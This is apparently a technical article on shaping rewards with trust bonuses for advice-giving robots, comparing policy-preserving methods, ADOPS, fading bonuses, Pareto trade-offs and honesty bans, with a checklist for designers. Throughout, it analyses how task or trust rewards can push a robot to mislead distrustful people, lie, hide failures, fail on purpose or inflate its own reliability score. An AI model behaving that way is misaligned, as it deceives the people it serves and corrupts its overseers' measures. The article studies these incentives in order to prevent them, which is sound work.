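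Guo and colleagues' 2021 bonus gives about 30.2 for correct advice at the first site. To cancel it later, the program must subtract 30.2/0.9 (about 33.6) at the second site or 30.2/0.9¹⁴ (about 132) at the fifteenth. Either way, honesty no longer earns extra reward over the whole mission, and the robot's best policy is again to mislead distrustful people.

If a bonus depends only on the current level of trust, taking it back one step later produces an ordinary potential-based bonus. For a bonus of b times trust, the potential is b/γ times trust. The conversion is more useful for bonuses that depend on the robot's history or on a changing estimator. It requires that the bonus not depend on later actions. Spreading the score from a final questionnaire over all the earlier steps would break that condition.

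The main experiments used bonuses for exploration, not for trust. In one, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The only task reward came at the goal, and the bonus encouraged the agent to visit squares it had rarely entered. The table shows the results for the setting where the bonus distorted the task most. In the last three rows, the program first subtracted the average bonus from each bonus.

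| Bonus | Training steps until the agent had learned the task | Average steps to the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | never learned it | – |
| Exploration bonus, never taken back | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Taken back after ten steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Taken back after one step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

With the ordinary bonus, the agent learned to delay reaching the goal to collect more of it. All three conversions shortened both the route and the training. But the agent was still 13 steps slower when the bonus was subtracted at the end than when it was subtracted after ten steps, even though both versions have the same optimal policy under the theorem. Subtracting the bonus late makes it hard for an agent to learn that the bonus adds nothing overall, which helps early in training and can hurt later. Without the adjustment for the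 average bonus, the version that subtracted everything at the end never learned the task.

The delay becomes unmanageable in long tasks. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are rare and an episode can last 4,500 steps. With γ = 0.99, taking back an early exploration bonus at the end multiplies it by roughly 10¹⁹. The agent learned to stand still and never scored. An agent whose bonus was taken back after one step did better, but still scored significantly less than one that kept the bonus.

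### Correcting the bonus or fading it out

Forbes and colleagues proposed a different method, ADOPS, which changes the bonus only where it would change the robot's choice. ADOPS keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep the action at least as good overall.

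Suppose a trust bonus favours correct advice by 26.4 points in a one-site search mission. If the person's trust is two thirds, correct advice is already better for the task, so ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged. If the person's trust is one third, wrong advice is better for the task by 12.81 points, so ADOPS reduces the bonus's advantage for correct advice to just under that amount. The bonus still favours correct advice, but wrong advice remains the better choice overall.

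A simpler option is to fade the bonus out during training, as Behboudian and colleagues do in a method called PIES. The program learns the value of the task and the value of the advice separately. When it chooses an action, it adds the two, with a weight on the advice that falls steadily to zero. In their tests, PIES found the best route despite bad advice. With good advice, it sped up learning on a 400-square grid and in balancing a pole on a cart.

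In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues faded the exploration bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. A variant of ADOPS that phased in its corrections did best, and was the only method that both preserved the optimal policy in theory and scored significantly higher than the ordinary exploration bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each). ADOPS depends on accurate estimates of future reward, and nobody appears to have tried it with a trust bonus.

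Fading a bonus out during training differs from the decay in Guo and colleagues' 2021 bonus. That bonus shrinks from site to site within each mission but returns at full size in the next, so it remains part of what the robot maximises.

### Choosing a different policy openly

None of these methods makes a fully trained robot more honest than the task reward already does. To change the policy, a designer can cap the loss of task reward, as in Guo and colleagues' 2023 method. The designer can also compare the available trade-offs and pick one, or forbid certain behaviour.

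Comparing trade-offs means treating task reward and trust as separate objectives. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard definition of a good compromise: a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The Pareto front is the set of all such policies. Three of the robots in the 2021 simulations illustrate the choice a designer would face. The figures are for an accurate robot and a distrustful person who follows the reverse-psychology model.

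| Robot | Average task reward | Average final trust |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes reverse psychology, no bonus | −768 | 0.22 |
| Assumes reverse psychology, with the 2021 bonus | −833 | 0.35 |
| Assumes disuse, no bonus (almost always honest) | −878 | 0.48 |

No robot in the table beats another on both trust and task reward. The most common way to choose is to multiply trust by a weight, add it to the task reward and pick the robot with the highest total. But Mannion and colleagues point out that weighted sums can miss some of the compromises, and here they miss the robot with the bonus, in the middle row. The first robot has the highest total if a full unit of trust is worth less than about 423 points, and the third does above that. A designer who used the first robot for half of the missions and the third for the other half would get the same average trust as the robot with the bonus, 0.35,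 and an average task reward of −823, which is 10 points better.

In 2023, Guo and colleagues considered looking for the Pareto front but decided against it because the computation can be heavy and choosing a point on the front takes expert knowledge. Yet their method amounts to a weighted sum of task reward and the share of correct recommendations, with the loss limit ε as the weight, so each positive ε gives one point on the front for those two objectives. They solved the mission for several values of ε and so computed part of the front, though they didn't present it that way. If they had reported the task reward and the share of correct recommendations for each ε, a designer could have chosen among those values directly.

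For larger problems, *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) breaks the search for the front into a series of single-objective problems. A potential-based bonus can also speed up the search. Mannion and colleagues proved that adding such a bonus to each objective leaves the front unchanged, because it shifts every policy's total on that objective by the same amount. In their experiments, a single agent learned faster with the bonus and found the same compromises. When several agents learned together, the bonus could change which compromises they reached.

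A designer can instead forbid false messages, which avoids having to decide how much reward honesty should earn. In the search mission, the rule could require the robot to recommend whichever option it estimates has the lower expected cost, and engineers could check its logs for compliance. The rule would stop the manipulation that comes from the task reward alone, which no policy-preserving bonus can do. If distrustful people do the opposite of what they hear, the rule would lose about as much task reward as the third robot in the table, 110 points. If they decide for themselves instead, the honest robot does best anyway.

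A ban also covers lies that don't reduce task reward, such as a false denial after the last delivery. A cap on performance loss would allow these lies. But a ban covers only what the designer thought to forbid. A robot can follow a rule against false statements and still drop bottles on purpose, choose easy jobs or leave out an awkward fact. A ban therefore works best without a trust bonus, which would give the robot an incentive to find whatever the rule missed.

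### Does calibrated trust remove the incentive?

One way to fix a trust bonus that rewards more trust without limit is to reward trust that matches the robot's reliability. Guo and colleagues allow for this with a variant of their bonus that rewards movement towards a target level of trust. The variant removes the robot's reason to push trust above the target, but gives it a reason to fail when trust is too high.

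Suppose a robot is right 75% of the time and the person's trust is 0.9, with α = 90 and β = 10. The potential is −100 times the distance between trust and 0.75, and the robot keeps the final potential. At the last site, a success would raise trust to 0.909 and leave a potential of −15.9, while a failure would lower trust to exactly 0.75 and leave a potential of 0, so the bonus favours failure. If the threat probability is 0.06 and the person follows the reverse-psychology model, the task reward still outweighs this bonus. But with a multiplier above about 244 instead of 100, the robot would recommend gear that it expects to be useless. Telling the person that the robot is wrong one time in four would be a better way to correct their trust, but in this model only successes and failures change trust.

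The designer also needs a way to set the target. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that tracks the gap between a user's trust and the system's estimated trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The chatbot estimated their trust from their ratings and whether they accepted each answer. Its trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, and changed whenever an observer recorded something good or bad about an answer.

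This chatbot had no reward for closing the gap between its trustworthiness and the user's trust, but in one legal session such a reward would have rewarded a flawed answer. The user's trust began at 0.658, which was 0.267 below the trustworthiness figure. The researchers then deliberately introduced a flaw into an answer. The trustworthiness figure fell to 0.730 while the user's trust stayed the same, so the gap shrank to 0.072.

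The opposite problem appeared when users trusted the system too much. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six of these cases, but by raising the trustworthiness figure, and the user's trust rose in three of them. Users' trust also did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws. Ding and colleagues say that the observers' entries are judgements and do not measure the quality of the answers. If a system were rewarded for a small gap and could influence those entries, raising its own trustworthiness figure would often be easier than changing the user's trust.

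Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, avoid a separate reliability score. They define miscalibration as the reward a team loses by following the wrong opinions:

miscalibration = reward from the best possible decisions − reward from the actual decisions

Researchers trained a program to indicate which opinions to follow and tested it on data from three earlier studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Following the program would have earned 10 to 38% more reward than the people earned. The calculation used recorded decisions, so it doesn't show how people would respond to the program.

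Using this measure as a trust bonus would be safe but would give the robot no new incentive. If the robot can't affect what the best possible decisions would earn, reducing miscalibration is the same as increasing task reward, so the bonus only multiplies the task reward and adds a constant. It therefore doesn't discourage manipulation. If the robot gives bad advice to a distrustful person, who does the opposite and walks safely into an empty building, that person has made the best decision and their trust scores as perfectly calibrated.

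Calibrated trust therefore works better as a design goal than as a reward term. To use it as a reward, the designer would need to measure the robot's reliability from independently recorded results on the same kind of task, and prevent the robot from earning the bonus by failing. Even then the robot would need its task reward, because trust is perfectly calibrated when a robot is right half the time and trusted half the time.

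### Checking a proposed bonus

A designer can find most of these problems before a robot meets anyone by working through four steps.

1. **Write down the bonus.** The formula should include the discount factor, the point at which the mission ends, what happens when a new person takes over, and which trust estimate the software adds and subtracts.
2. **Compute what remains at the end.** Add up the discounted bonuses for several different missions that start from the same state. If a proof shows that the total is always the same, the bonus is policy-preserving. If the totals differ, the difference is what the robot will work for besides the task.
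3. **List the actions that change trust but not results.** These include excuses, hidden failures, easy jobs, a more attentive manner, and anything that affects the trust estimate or the reliability score. For each one, compare the gain in bonus with the loss in task reward.
4. **Compare the task reward under both optimal policies.** Solve the task with and without the bonus, then score both policies on the task reward alone. Repeat this for different levels of initial trust and different assumptions about how people behave. Compare the robot's messages too, since a change from an apology to a denial may not affect the score.

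The second step can catch errors that testing misses. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's judgement of progress as the potential, and prove that wrong judgements can't change the best policy in an unending task. They also checked this on an example with three states, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for moving forward twice to the last state and loses 0.1 each time it goes back to the start or stays there. Moving forward was the best of the four possible policies under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward.

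But with a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a total of 0.71. This equals the task reward of 0.9 plus 0.81 − 1, so the agent's total still included the final potential. Other potentials would therefore have changed the result. With a potential of −2 in the last state and 0 elsewhere, finishing is worth 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72. Moving forward once and back again forever is worth −0.47, so the best policy is never to finish.

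Guo and colleagues' 2021 bonus shows why the fourth step has to cover different kinds of people. When the robot plans for reverse psychology, the bonus hardly affects the task reward if the person starts out trusting. If the person is distrustful, the bonus lowers the task reward when they do the opposite of the advice and raises it when they decide alone.
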